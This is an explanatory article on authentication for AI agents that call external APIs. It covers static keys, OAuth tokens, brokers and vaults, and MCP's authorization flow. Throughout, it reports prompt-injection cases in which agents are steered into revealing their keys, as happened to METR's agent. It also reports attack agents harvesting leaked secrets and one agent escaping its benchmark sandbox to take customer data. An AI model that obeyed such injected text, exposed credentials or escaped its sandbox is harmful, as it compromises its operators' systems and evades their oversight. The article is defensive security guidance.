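# Conditional access and least-privilege authentication for AI agents that connect to external data and APIs

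## How an AI agent connects to an outside service

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Most of the actions worth automating take place in another system, such as a customer database, a file store or a chat service. The agent reaches that system through its API (application programming interface, the interface a service offers to other programs) and must present a credential, which is data that shows who is calling or what the caller may do. The simplest credential is a static key, a long-lived secret that works until someone changes or revokes it. The main alternatives are short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and managed identities, which the hosting platform attaches to running software so that the software stores no secret. A company can also add conditional access, a set of rules that its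 identity provider (the system that holds its accounts and sign-ins) applies when a caller requests a token. These controls serve least privilege, the principle that a caller gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

A company assistant might read a customer database and a shared drive, then post a weekly summary to a chat channel. It could run when an employee asks for the summary, or on a schedule with nobody signed in. Both versions do the same work with the same three services, but the scheduled one has no person whose permissions it could borrow. That changes which credentials it can hold and how much harm those credentials could allow.

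### What happens when the agent calls a tool

The model never opens the database itself. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for its Claude models, the developer gives the model a list of tools with the inputs each one expects, and the model responds with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The surrounding program runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. OpenAI's models follow the same exchange, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*. For the assistant, one round goes like this:

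1. The program sends the model the employee's request and a list of three tools: query the customer database, read a file from the shared drive, post a message.
2. The model proposes a call, for example a query for accounts that changed in the past week.
3. The program finds the credential for the database, attaches it to a request and sends the request over the network.
4. The database service checks the credential, decides whether this caller may run this query, and sends back either rows or an error.
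5. The program passes the rows to the model, which proposes another call or writes its final answer.

Designs differ most in where they keep the credential. Often it is within the agent's reach, in a configuration file or an environment variable (a named setting that a program reads from the machine it runs on). In most production deployments the agent carries its tokens as it works, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*. The other approach, which Anthropic describes in *Authenticate with vaults*, keeps credentials in a store outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the platform replaces it with the real credential as the request leaves, so the agent never sees the credential.

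That method fails when a service requires the caller to compute a signature from the secret, because a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. Also, if a program inside the sandbox uses the stored secret to fetch another token, the new token is visible in the sandbox. Anthropic advises doing that exchange outside the sandbox and storing the new token in the vault.

The program also needs a connector for every service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets an AI application use a server's tools and data, gives those connectors a common form. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the host. The host creates one client for each server, combines the servers' tool lists into one registry for the model, and sends each call the model proposes through the matching client. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) also makes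 the host responsible for consent and security policy, and has it keep the full conversation so that each server receives only the context it needs.

An MCP server often connects an assistant to another service, such as a customer database, which involves two credential checks. The assistant's client presents a credential to the MCP server, and the MCP server presents one to the database. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to use a separate token for the database and prohibits it from forwarding the token it received from the client.

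The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorization optional and does not settle what kind of credential the client presents. A local server, which runs on the same machine as the AI application, should take its credentials from that machine's environment. A remote server can accept tokens, API keys or custom headers, though the protocol's documentation recommends OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited permissions. A reviewer who hears that a connection "uses MCP" therefore still has to ask whether and how the server checks its callers.

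### The words for credentials and permissions

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. An MCP server returns a 401 error if the caller's token is invalid or has expired, and a 403 error if the token is valid but lacks permission for the operation.

Static keys and ordinary access tokens are both bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, without proof of ownership. Model Context Protocol warns that someone who steals the assistant's token can send requests that look legitimate to the service. Tokens usually limit the damage from theft better than static keys because they expire sooner and grant less access.

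An authorization server checks requests for access and issues access tokens. In a company, it is usually part of the identity provider. Suppose an employee connects the assistant to the shared drive and approves its request to read files. Her approval creates a grant, a standing permission that allows the server to issue tokens to the assistant. The server then issues an access token, usually a short-lived one, and may add a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the assistant can use to get new access tokens without asking her again. The grant outlasts any single access token, but once it ends, the refresh fails and she has to approve the connection again.

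An access token has two limits, its scopes and its audience. A scope is a named permission, such as reading files. Anthropic's vault documentation includes a sample Slack credential for a user called Alice, with one scope for reading channels and another for writing messages. The audience is the one service for which the authorization server issued the token, and no other service should accept it. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that every token in Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity provider, has exactly one audience. A caller that needs several services typically needs a token for each, so the assistant would hold three.

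### Whose name is on the token

A token has a subject as well as an audience. The subject is the identity to which the authorization server issued the token. Microsoft describes three ways an agent can appear to a service, each with a different subject.

| Pattern | Subject of the token | Where the agent appears | What limits its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | The signed-in user | In a separate field, as the actor | The user's own permissions and the scopes that the agent holds |
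| Application-only access | The agent | As the subject | The permissions that an administrator gave the agent |
| The agent's own user account | The account that an administrator created for the agent | In a separate field, as the actor | The scopes that the agent holds and the account's own permissions |

The on-request version of the assistant fits delegated access, which Microsoft calls the most common pattern. It can read only what the employee can read, so two employees who ask for the same summary may get different ones. The service has to check both the user and the agent named in the token. If a log records only the subject, forty queries that the assistant runs in a minute will look like the employee's own. *Agent identity in tokens*, from the identity provider Auth0, also makes the user the subject and puts the agent in an actor field. When the agent exchanges the user's first token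 for one that another service will accept, that field also records the application where the request began.

With application-only access, the agent calls the service under its own identity. Microsoft's example, which is close to the scheduled assistant, is an agent that writes a daily report and sends it to a group of employees. An agent that is talking to a user may also call a text-message service this way, because the user has no account there.

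No employee's permissions limit what the scheduled assistant can read, so an administrator has to set the limit. If the administrator lets it read every customer record, the Monday summary can reveal details from those records to everyone in the chat channel, including people who aren't allowed to open them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raise this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper. They ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the people who receive the answer have a right to see it.

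The third pattern suits an agent that has to behave like a member of staff, with a mailbox, a calendar and a place in group chats. An administrator creates a user account in the company directory and links it to the agent. Microsoft notes that the account cannot sign in on its own; the agent has to request the token through its own identity.

This account can look like an employee's to a service that checks only the token's subject type. In Microsoft's list of token fields, the subject type is "user" for both employees and agents' accounts, and a separate field distinguishes them. Services that have only had human users may not check that field. Auth0 similarly warns its customers not to assume that a token's subject is always a user.

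In every pattern, Microsoft's design gives the agent a parent object called the agent identity blueprint. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the blueprint holds the credentials and each agent identity holds the permissions, so theft of the blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity under it. If a company creates the assistant and ten other agents from one blueprint, all eleven appear under separate names in its logs but share one set of credentials.

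The subject also determines which conditional access rules apply, and a rule for employees does not reach the scheduled assistant.

### Why least privilege matters more for an agent

A program that compiles a weekly summary runs the same queries every Monday, so its developer can read the code and list the permissions it needs. An agent picks its queries while it runs, and a slightly different request or an unexpected file can lead it to a tool it has never used. Booth and colleagues ask reviewers, as an open question, how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

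An overly generous guess about what access an agent needs does more harm when the agent works fast. The same paper predicts that the scale and range of automated actions could grow exponentially as agents spread, but it offers no measurements. The risk doesn't depend on the growth rate, because an agent with access to the whole customer table can go through it before any colleague notices that something is wrong.

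Agents also read text that nobody at the company wrote. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that steers it to act against the wishes of its user or operator. It works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. *Credentials should never reach the model*, a post by the software vendor DataRobot, gives the example of a document containing instructions for the agent to read out its own environment, which may hold secrets, and send the contents to an outside address. The assistant could find such text in a comment field that customers fill in, or in a file on the shared drive.

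An attacker may be able to use a prompt injection to steal the credential, and Anthropic has redesigned a product to prevent this. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service in which the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The engineers decided against relying on narrow scopes, because that approach depends on there being things a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. They moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

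That is a fair objection to relying on least privilege alone, but least privilege is still needed because an injection can do harm without stealing anything. If the injected text leads the model to propose a harmful call, the platform will attach a genuine credential to it, and the service will receive a valid token from a known caller. The token's permissions then limit the harm. If the assistant's database token allows only reading, no text in a customer comment can make the assistant delete a record. If its chat token covers every channel, the same comment might lead it to post customer details in a channel that includes outside guests.

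Some exposure remains even with tight scopes, because the assistant must both read customer data and post messages to do its job. The Model Context Protocol's tool guidelines recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the inputs before sending them. This works for the on-request version if the employee reads what she approves. The scheduled version runs on Monday morning with nobody to ask, so any call its permissions allow will go through.

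## Why static keys are a weak credential for an agent

A static key is the quickest credential to set up for the scheduled assistant. A developer creates one on the database vendor's settings page and pastes it into the assistant's configuration, and the Monday summary works that afternoon. The developer doesn't have to build a sign-in page or ask an employee for consent.

In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo draw on public comments about NIST's concept paper on agent identity to make four objections to static keys. A key does not prove who is using it, it gives broad access, it lasts a long time, and people leave it in configuration files and logs. These objections are not equally strong, and the first applies just as much to ordinary OAuth tokens.

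### Who is using the key

When the assistant sends its key, the database service finds the account the key belongs to and allows the call. The service can log which key was used but not who sent it. If the company creates a separate key for each agent, the log at least distinguishes one agent from another. The log can't show which agent made a call when several agents share a key, or when an employee gives an agent her own credentials, which NIST describes as already common.

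Replacing a static key with an ordinary access token doesn't solve this identity problem, because the token is a bearer credential too. The remedy is to make the caller prove possession. NIST's post points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the authorization server ties the token to a private key held by the caller, and the caller uses that key to sign a fresh proof for each request. A copied token then doesn't work without the private key.

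An attack in October 2026 showed that a thief who holds an application's credentials faces few obstacles. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX, an open-source tool whose AI agents plan and carry out a break-in to reach a goal the operator sets. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group made more than 151,000 attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed. Almost 98% of the attempts ran into account lockouts.

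The group also held stolen credentials for cloud applications made by ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. An application signs in with no person present, so the agents could use these credentials directly. The agents used four of them to sign in to customers' systems more than 200 times in under four minutes. Huntress, a security firm, found successful sign-ins from the attackers' address at more than 300 tenants (separate customer spaces in Microsoft's cloud). Nobody has established how the group obtained the credentials.

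### What the key allows and how long it lasts

Some static credentials can be restricted, so NIST's statement that API keys provide "broad, unscoped access" is too strong as a general claim. Microsoft's Azure Storage, for example, issues signed links called shared access signatures, and DZone notes that their owner can limit which files a link opens, with what permissions and for how long. Some AI model providers let customers restrict a key to one project and cap its spending.

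Those controls help only if the owner uses them. In July 2020, Microsoft accidentally published one such link on GitHub. It exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords and secret keys, and worked for nearly three years.

A badly chosen permission does the same damage whatever credential is used to exploit it. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who controlled two service principals, the identities that Microsoft Entra gives to applications. The intruder used one of them to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes and deleted most of the storage accounts it targeted. The deletions succeeded because administrators had given the identity roles that allowed them, though locks on some resources blocked other attempts. A client secret (an application's stored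 password) for one of the two identities had appeared in a public GitHub post, but Microsoft could not confirm that the intruder got in that way.

NIST acknowledges that moving to modern protocols does not by itself fix broad access. But OAuth does make narrow access easier to maintain, because a client names the scopes it wants when it requests a token, whereas a key keeps the permissions it was given when it was created.

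The complaint that static keys last too long has better evidence. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026, the company writes in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. GitGuardian had found these credentials, so the figure measures how rarely owners cancel exposed secrets and is weaker evidence about keys in general. It is still a poor result, since owners have the most reason to cancel exposed keys.

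An expiry date helps only if it is near. In one customer's tenant, the ConnectWise intruders added new secrets that were set to expire in 2028.

### Where keys end up

GitGuardian's software detected 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, 34% more than in 2024, though some of them may never have worked. In early research, Microsoft also found more than 40,000 exposed credentials across 2,500 company tenants, about 16 per tenant.

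Deleting a key from a file doesn't remove it from the repository, because Git keeps earlier versions. GitGuardian built a simulated repository with nine credentials in configuration files, old commits and side branches, and had a copy of the AI agent ARTEX examine it without a dedicated secret scanner. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, and others only asked it to assess the repository's security. It found eight of the nine credentials in every run in which it investigated, and it began searching within 6 to 13 seconds with both kinds of prompt. One of the keys it found had been in the code for only one commit.

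The underlying model declined to use the credentials, so the test shows only that the agent could find them. GitGuardian also designed the repository and sells a remedy for the problem. Still, the agent needed only ordinary search commands to find the credentials.

An agent can also give away its own key. Microsoft (2026) found this weakness in a GitHub add-on that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a project's issues and comments, which strangers can write. The add-on removed secrets from the environment of the commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool had no such protection and could read the API key for the model.

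METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, lost a key in a similar way. An attacker found a dashboard for one of its agents exposed on the internet, prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports METR's estimate that the stolen credits would have cost about $600,000. The theft was possible only because the agent could read its own key and the key still worked after it was stolen.

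### Keys, tokens and managed identities compared

| | Static key | OAuth access token | Managed identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity proved | None beyond possession of the key | Names a user or agent, but a plain token does not prove that its holder is the one named | The hosting platform establishes which software is asking and supplies it with a token |
| Audience | Usually none stated; the key works wherever its issuer accepts it | One service | One service for each token |
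| Scope | Anything from the whole account to a few operations, depending on the service and the owner's settings | The scopes listed in the token | The permissions that an administrator gave the identity |
| Lifetime | Until someone changes or revokes it, unless the service offers an expiry date | Usually short | Short for each token; the identity lasts until someone deletes it |
| Revocation | Cancel the key at the service, then update every program that used it | End the grant to stop new tokens; a token already issued may work until it expires | Remove the permissions or delete the identity; there is no stored secret to replace |
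| Can a central policy act? | Rarely for an API key, because the service checks it without asking the identity provider | Yes, when the client asks for a token | An administrator can change its permissions centrally; whether conditional access rules apply depends on the provider |

A client secret belongs in the first column even though it is part of OAuth. An application presents it to the authorization server to get access tokens, so whoever steals it can keep getting new tokens. A reviewer who hears that a connection "uses OAuth" should ask whether the agent stores a client secret. Managed identities remove the need to store one.

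### How long a leaked credential works

A credential that leaks at a random moment in its lifetime stays valid for half that lifetime on average. A key that a company replaces every 90 days would therefore work for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a 60-minute token, so the key's exposure is 2,160 times as long.

This calculation underestimates the exposure from static keys. It assumes that the company replaces them on schedule, and GitGuardian's retest suggests that many owners don't. It also assumes that the leak happens at a random moment, but a developer who pastes a new key into code on its first day leaks it with nearly all 90 days left. The gap between keys and tokens narrows if the company notices every leak and cancels the credential within an hour, because the key's exposure then falls to about an hour while the token's stays at half an hour.

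Even half an hour may be too long to leave a leaked secret valid. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. In one case the agent found a leaked client secret and signed in to Entra as the application it belonged to. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for secrets. Help Net Security adds that a batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong API version, and that the agent corrected the error and succeeded about 28 seconds later without human help.

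Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five minutes come from a single observed case, not an average. The tool is also in some doubt, because Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributes the case to agent software in general and does not name ARTEX. Neither point changes the calculation. A 60-minute token leaked at a random point in its lifetime still works five minutes later 55 times out of 60, or about 92% of the time. If the agent had found a fresh access token instead of a client secret, expiry alone would probably not have stopped it.

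Expiry protects against thieves who act slowly or need access for a long time. With a 60-minute token, a thief could not have run models at METR's expense for three weeks. If a key rotated every 90 days leaks at a random point in that period, it stays valid for at least 21 more days about 77% of the time. A short-lived token left in an old commit or log file will also have expired by the time an agent finds it while searching years of code history.

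Thieves who collect credentials in bulk rely on those credentials staying valid. Biometric Update reports that Google's threat researchers found an exposed server where an attacker had a working dashboard for organising and checking stolen secrets. It held more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys for cloud platforms and AI services. Some may not have worked, which is presumably why the attacker wanted to check them. Tokens that expire after an hour would all have been useless by the next morning.

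Amazon described a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole API keys for about a month from 3 October 2026. The agents took the keys from AI applications that companies had left open to the internet, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. They then used the pool to pay for the model requests they needed to find more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes Amazon's caution that not all of the hundreds of targets in the agents' records were victims.

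ARTEX's author, a GitHub user called Autumn-27, presented it as an aid to authorised security testing. Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026, and attackers began using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). After a breach at a South Korean finance company in October, the author closed the source code, but other users had already made more than 12,000 copies. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it.

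In one incident with no hostile operator, a researcher was running ARTEX in a benchmark when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and took customer data from an internal sales application at WorkOS, a platform for software developers. WorkOS then replaced the credentials of the services connected to that application.

The tool adds speed and persistence to methods attackers already used, and Microsoft says it introduces no new techniques. A company that left a valid key in public code was already exposed in 2022, but it would now have less time to notice the leak.

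### When a key is the only option

Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, found that 51% of the external actions set up in agentic chatbots use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. The company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, gives two reasons in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. He says that a hard-coded key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and that the business users who set up many of these agents know passwords and API keys but have never learned OAuth.

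The number comes from a vendor with an interest in the problem, and it counts configured actions, so it doesn't show what share of agents hold such a key or how much data those keys can reach. His explanation is plausible without the number. The company also found that 65.4% of the chatbots had never been used, yet their credentials were still live, so a key that took two minutes to create can keep working after everyone has forgotten why it exists.

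The simplicity of static keys has some security value. A developer can easily understand a key, while an OAuth connection adds consent screens, refresh tokens and more settings to get wrong. Attackers can steal OAuth tokens too. A key with a spending limit may be enough protection for a service that holds public data, such as a weather feed.

Many services accept nothing else, and the company then has to make the key behave as much like a token as the service allows. For the assistant's database, that could mean:

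- a separate key for this one agent, so that the log identifies it and the company can cancel it without stopping anything else;
- read-only access to the tables that the summary uses, if the vendor offers restricted keys;
- an expiry date and a spending limit, where the service has them;
- a list of every program that uses the key, because nobody dares to cancel a key when they can't tell what will break.

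In Infosecurity Magazine, a security firm advises companies to respond to a leaked static key by creating a replacement, moving every program to it, cancelling the old key, and then testing that the service refuses it. If an attacker needs only five minutes to use the key, a company may have to cancel it first and accept the outage. Removing the key from the code can wait, because that doesn't affect existing copies.

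No key can meet the ten principles for agent identity that NIST published in October 2026, which say an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not yet fully satisfy all ten. A restricted key that expires in a month comes close on those three points, but it is still a bearer credential, and the company's identity provider plays no part in the access decision.

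### Vaults and brokers

A company can also keep the key away from the agent. The simplest way is a vault, a protected store that releases a secret only to callers on its access list and logs each read. This keeps keys out of source code and configuration files. But if the assistant's program fetches the key from the vault and keeps it in its own memory or environment, the agent may still be able to read it, which was all METR's attacker needed.

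A credential broker closes that gap by making the call itself:

1. The agent sends the broker a request for the database, without the key.
2. The broker checks which agent is asking and whether its rules allow this request.
3. The broker takes the key from its store, adds it and forwards the request to the database.
4. The database returns the rows to the broker, which passes them to the agent.

Anthropic's vaults work on this principle. Prompt injection can still lead the agent to request a harmful call, but the broker can supply some of the limits that the key lacks. If a database vendor issues only keys with full access, the broker can allow only reads, log each call under the agent's own name and block calls beyond a daily limit.

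The agent still has to authenticate to the broker. If it uses another static key, anyone who steals that key can use the broker from anywhere, so a short-lived token or a managed identity is a good choice here.

The broker also becomes a much more valuable target. OpenCode, which makes an open-source AI coding agent, offers a service called Console that lets a team share access to AI models. Console stores the team's keys for providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and uses them on members' behalf, so members never see them. On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed that someone had broken into a legacy system behind Console the night before, while OpenCode was shutting that system down. The keys that customers had saved there may have leaked. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the incident affected 1.4% of Console's users, all of whom had linked outside providers.

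Console had hidden the keys from team members, as intended. But a broker has to hold each key in a form it can use, and the model providers would accept these static keys from anyone. Ending the intruder's access to Console therefore did not invalidate the stolen keys, and each customer had to replace its own.

A month later, a flaw in Azure API Management, a Microsoft gateway that companies place in front of their APIs, caused the same problem on a larger scale. Microsoft found the flaw on 18 November and closed the access path the next day, but warned that this did not cancel credentials already taken. Keeping secrets in a vault does not protect them from an intruder who controls a program the vault trusts. Microsoft first recommended that customers keep secrets in Key Vault, then said in an update that secrets there might also be exposed if the gateway referred to them, according to iTnews'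 *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw?*.

Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has appeared in a breach, uses the gateway to issue keys to its subscribers. It warned subscribers but let them decide whether to replace their keys, because forcing a change would have broken their connections. It had no reports of unusual activity. For a company with more sensitive data behind its gateway, the same choice could be harmful.

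Whether a broker is worth this risk depends on how often brokers and agents are breached. If ten agents each hold one key and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, the company should expect to lose 0.2 keys a year. A broker that holds all ten keys and has the same 2% chance also loses 0.2 keys a year on average, but it loses them all at once. So the broker reduces the expected loss only if it is harder to break into than an agent. It is reasonable to expect this, because agents read text from strangers and a broker can ignore the content of what it forwards. It is less likely if the broker is an old system that nobody maintains.

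Customers can limit the damage if a broker fails. OpenCode's users were advised to give Console a dedicated, restricted key and never one that their production systems also use. An intruder then gets one limited key, which the customer can cancel without taking down anything else.

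## How an agent gets an OAuth token for one service

If a service supports OAuth, an agent can get its own limited token, so no broker has to hold a static key for that service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July 2026 defines one flow for getting such a token. According to MCP's *Authorization*, the flow is based on OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the OAuth standard, and adds rules for clients and servers that have not interacted before.

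Suppose the vendor of the company's shared drive runs a remote MCP server, and an employee wants the assistant to read her files through it. Authorization is optional in MCP, so the OAuth flow applies only if the vendor supports it. Local servers should not use this flow because they get their credentials from their environment.

### Finding the authorization server

The assistant starts without a token and without the address of any authorization server. It gets the address from the MCP server's refusal:

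1. The assistant sends the drive's MCP server a request with no token. The server refuses with a 401 error and can include the address of a metadata document in the reply.
2. The assistant fetches that document, which lists at least one authorization server that issues tokens for the drive.
3. The assistant chooses one and fetches that server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for approval and for tokens.

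If the 401 reply contains no address, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) has the client try two standard locations on the MCP server. If both are empty, the client must stop or use preconfigured values.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, argues that with this design the agent doesn't have to infer the right authorization server and can't be tricked into using the wrong one. That holds if ordinary program code discovers the server. If a developer lets the model decide where the employee should sign in, text in a file could still direct her to a fake sign-in page.

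Discovery also can't show that the MCP server is trustworthy, since a malicious one can list a malicious authorization server. The client can at least detect an authorization server that claims another's identity. Each authorization server's metadata includes its issuer, the identifier under which it issues tokens, and the client must discard the metadata if that issuer differs from the one it used to find the metadata. A later check works only if the client has recorded the right issuer.

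Fetching these documents is risky because an unfamiliar server supplies their addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a malicious MCP server that supplies an address inside the client's own network. In a cloud, that address could belong to the internal service that gives programs their credentials, and an error message might then pass that service's response back to the attacker. The risk is greatest for an assistant that runs on a company's servers, because it can reach such services. Its operator should block requests to private network addresses, including those reached through redirects, and consider sending all discovery traffic through a proxy that enforces these blocks.

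### Registering the client

An authorization server has to know which application is requesting access so that it can show the employee the application's name and send the result to the right place. OAuth identifies each application by a client ID. Developers have traditionally registered their application by hand with every authorization server it uses, but the Model Context Protocol's maintainers consider this impossible for their protocol. If 50 AI applications each used the same 1,000 authorization servers, they would need 50,000 registrations.

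Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives clients four options, in this order of preference:

1. Use a client ID that someone registered in advance.
2. Use a Client ID Metadata Document, a file that the application's maker publishes on its own web domain.
3. Use dynamic client registration, in which the authorization server creates a client ID on request.
4. Ask the user to enter a client ID.

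Metadata documents would reduce the 50,000 registrations to 50 files. Each file gives an application's name and its redirect addresses, where it can receive the result of an approval. The file's web address serves as the client ID. When the assistant presents that address, the drive's authorization server fetches the file, checks that the client ID inside matches the address exactly, and checks that the file lists the redirect address in the request.

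Trust in the application then depends on its web domain. Under the proposal that introduced these documents to Model Context Protocol, an authorization server can accept any client that publishes one, or only clients from domains it trusts. Accepting only trusted domains is better for company data, because anyone can publish a file under a well-known application's name, while controlling that application's domain is much harder.

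Desktop applications weaken this protection. They often receive the result at an address on the user's computer, and another program on that computer could present the same client ID and wait there for the result. According to the Model Context Protocol, metadata documents alone cannot prevent this impersonation. The authorization server must show the employee the hostname of the redirect address, and it should add a warning if every listed address is local. But she'll see the same warning for honest desktop applications, so it probably won't stop her from approving a dishonest one.

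The July revision also deprecated dynamic registration. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months, so reviewers can expect to see dynamic registration until at least July 2027.

The revision also clarified that a client must store its client ID and secret under the issuer that provided them and never send them to another authorization server. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the drive's MCP server could make it list a new authorization server and collect the client secrets of every application that connected. If the listed server changes, a client with manually registered credentials should show an error. A client with a metadata document can continue, because the new server can fetch the document.

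### The employee's approval and the code exchange

The assistant can now ask for access. In the steps below, a hash is the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

1. The assistant generates a long random secret, the code verifier, and computes its hash, the code challenge. It also records the issuer of the authorization server.
2. It opens the employee's browser at the authorization server's approval page. The request carries the client ID, the redirect address, the scopes, the code challenge and a resource parameter that names the drive's MCP server.
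3. The authorization server signs the employee in and shows her which application is asking. She approves.
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant's redirect address with an authorization code, and should include its own issuer.
5. The assistant compares the issuer with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code, the verifier and the resource parameter directly to the authorization server.
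6. The authorization server hashes the verifier, compares the result with the challenge from step 2, and issues an access token. It may add a refresh token.
7. The assistant attaches the token to every request it sends to the drive's MCP server, always in a header and never in the web address.

The browser only ever handles the code, because web addresses end up in histories and logs. Someone could still copy the code from there, so the flow uses PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), the method behind the verifier and the challenge:

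challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is the hash function, and BASE64URL encodes its output in URL-safe characters. A thief who has copied both the code and the challenge still lacks the verifier, which has about 10^77 possible values if it holds 256 random bits. MCP clients must use PKCE, and they must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for it.

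PKCE protects the authorization code from outsiders, but it doesn't help if the assistant sends the code to the wrong server, because it sends the verifier too. An assistant with several connections may use several authorization servers, and an attacker could control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker's server gets the assistant to send it a code that a legitimate server issued.

The issuer check prevents this. The assistant expects a response from the attacker's server, but the response names the honest server as its issuer, so the assistant must reject it before sending the code anywhere. The specification requires comparing the two issuers character by character. If they don't match, the assistant must also not display any error text from the response, because an attacker may have written it.

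Authorization servers don't yet have to include their issuer in the response. If the issuer is missing, the client must reject the response when the metadata indicates that the response will include one, and otherwise proceeds without checking the issuer. An attacker who controls the metadata can leave out that indication, so the protection works only if the honest server includes its issuer anyway. The maintainers expect a later revision to require servers to include the issuer.

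The authorization server sends the code to the redirect address in the request, so it must accept only an address that exactly matches one the client registered or listed. If it accepted any address on the same domain, for example, an attacker could look for a page there that forwards visitors elsewhere and use it to capture the code.

The client should also include a random value called state in its request and discard any response that doesn't return it. This prevents an attacker from inserting a response to a request that the assistant never made.

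These steps need a person at a browser, at least the first time, so the scheduled assistant has to either request tokens in its own name or rely on an approval someone gave earlier.

### A token for one server only

The resource parameter protects the employee from the MCP servers themselves. Suppose the company's identity provider issues tokens for ten MCP servers, and an intruder controls one of them. The assistant sends that server a valid token with every call. The intruder can use the token at the other nine servers if it names no audience, but they should refuse it if it names only the compromised server.

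A token is limited to one MCP server only if the client names that server when it requests the token, the authorization server writes the name into the token as its audience, and the MCP server checks for its own name on every request. The client must send the name even if the authorization server ignores it. If a token has no audience, the MCP server must verify another way that it is the intended recipient, or refuse the token.

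The assistant, as the client, must also send an MCP server only tokens issued by that server's own authorization server. Otherwise, a hostile server could collect the employee's token for an unrelated service.

An MCP server that sits in front of another service can break these rules by accident. For example, if the company runs an MCP server for its customer database, the easiest design is for the assistant to obtain a database token and the MCP server to forward it. MCP's documentation calls this token passthrough. The developer avoids a registration and a second set of credentials, and the token still identifies the employee to the database.

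The shortcut has several costs:

- The MCP server has to accept a token that names another service as its audience, so it gives up the check that keeps out tokens from elsewhere. A thief who stole a database token in some other way could use the MCP server to extract data.
- The assistant holds a token that works at the database directly. If the MCP server limits how many records a caller can read per hour, the assistant can go around the limit.
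- The MCP server may be unable to read the token, in which case it can't tell one client from another. The database's log may show a caller other than the MCP server that sent the request.

The loss of the audience check matters from the first day and is reason enough for the specification's ban on passthrough. The maintainers also argue that a server that only forwards requests today may need its own controls later, but this is a weaker reason because a developer could add them then.

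### Carrying the employee's authority to the next service

If the MCP server can't forward the employee's token, it needs a different one for the database. It could use its own credential, but then every employee's request would reach the database under the same identity. The database couldn't apply each person's permissions, so the MCP server would have to enforce them itself.

OAuth's token exchange avoids this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published the method as RFC 8693. For the database it works like this:

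1. The assistant calls the MCP server with a token whose subject is the employee and whose audience is the MCP server.
2. The MCP server checks the token and sends it to the authorization server as the subject token. It authenticates itself and names the database as the audience it wants.
3. The authorization server decides whether this MCP server may act for this employee at the database. If so, it issues a second token with the employee as subject and the database as audience.
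4. The MCP server calls the database with the second token.

The MCP server can also send an actor token, which identifies the party acting for the employee. Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow serves the same purpose in Entra, with its own request format. The flow requires a signed-in user's token, so the scheduled assistant can't use it when running under its own identity.

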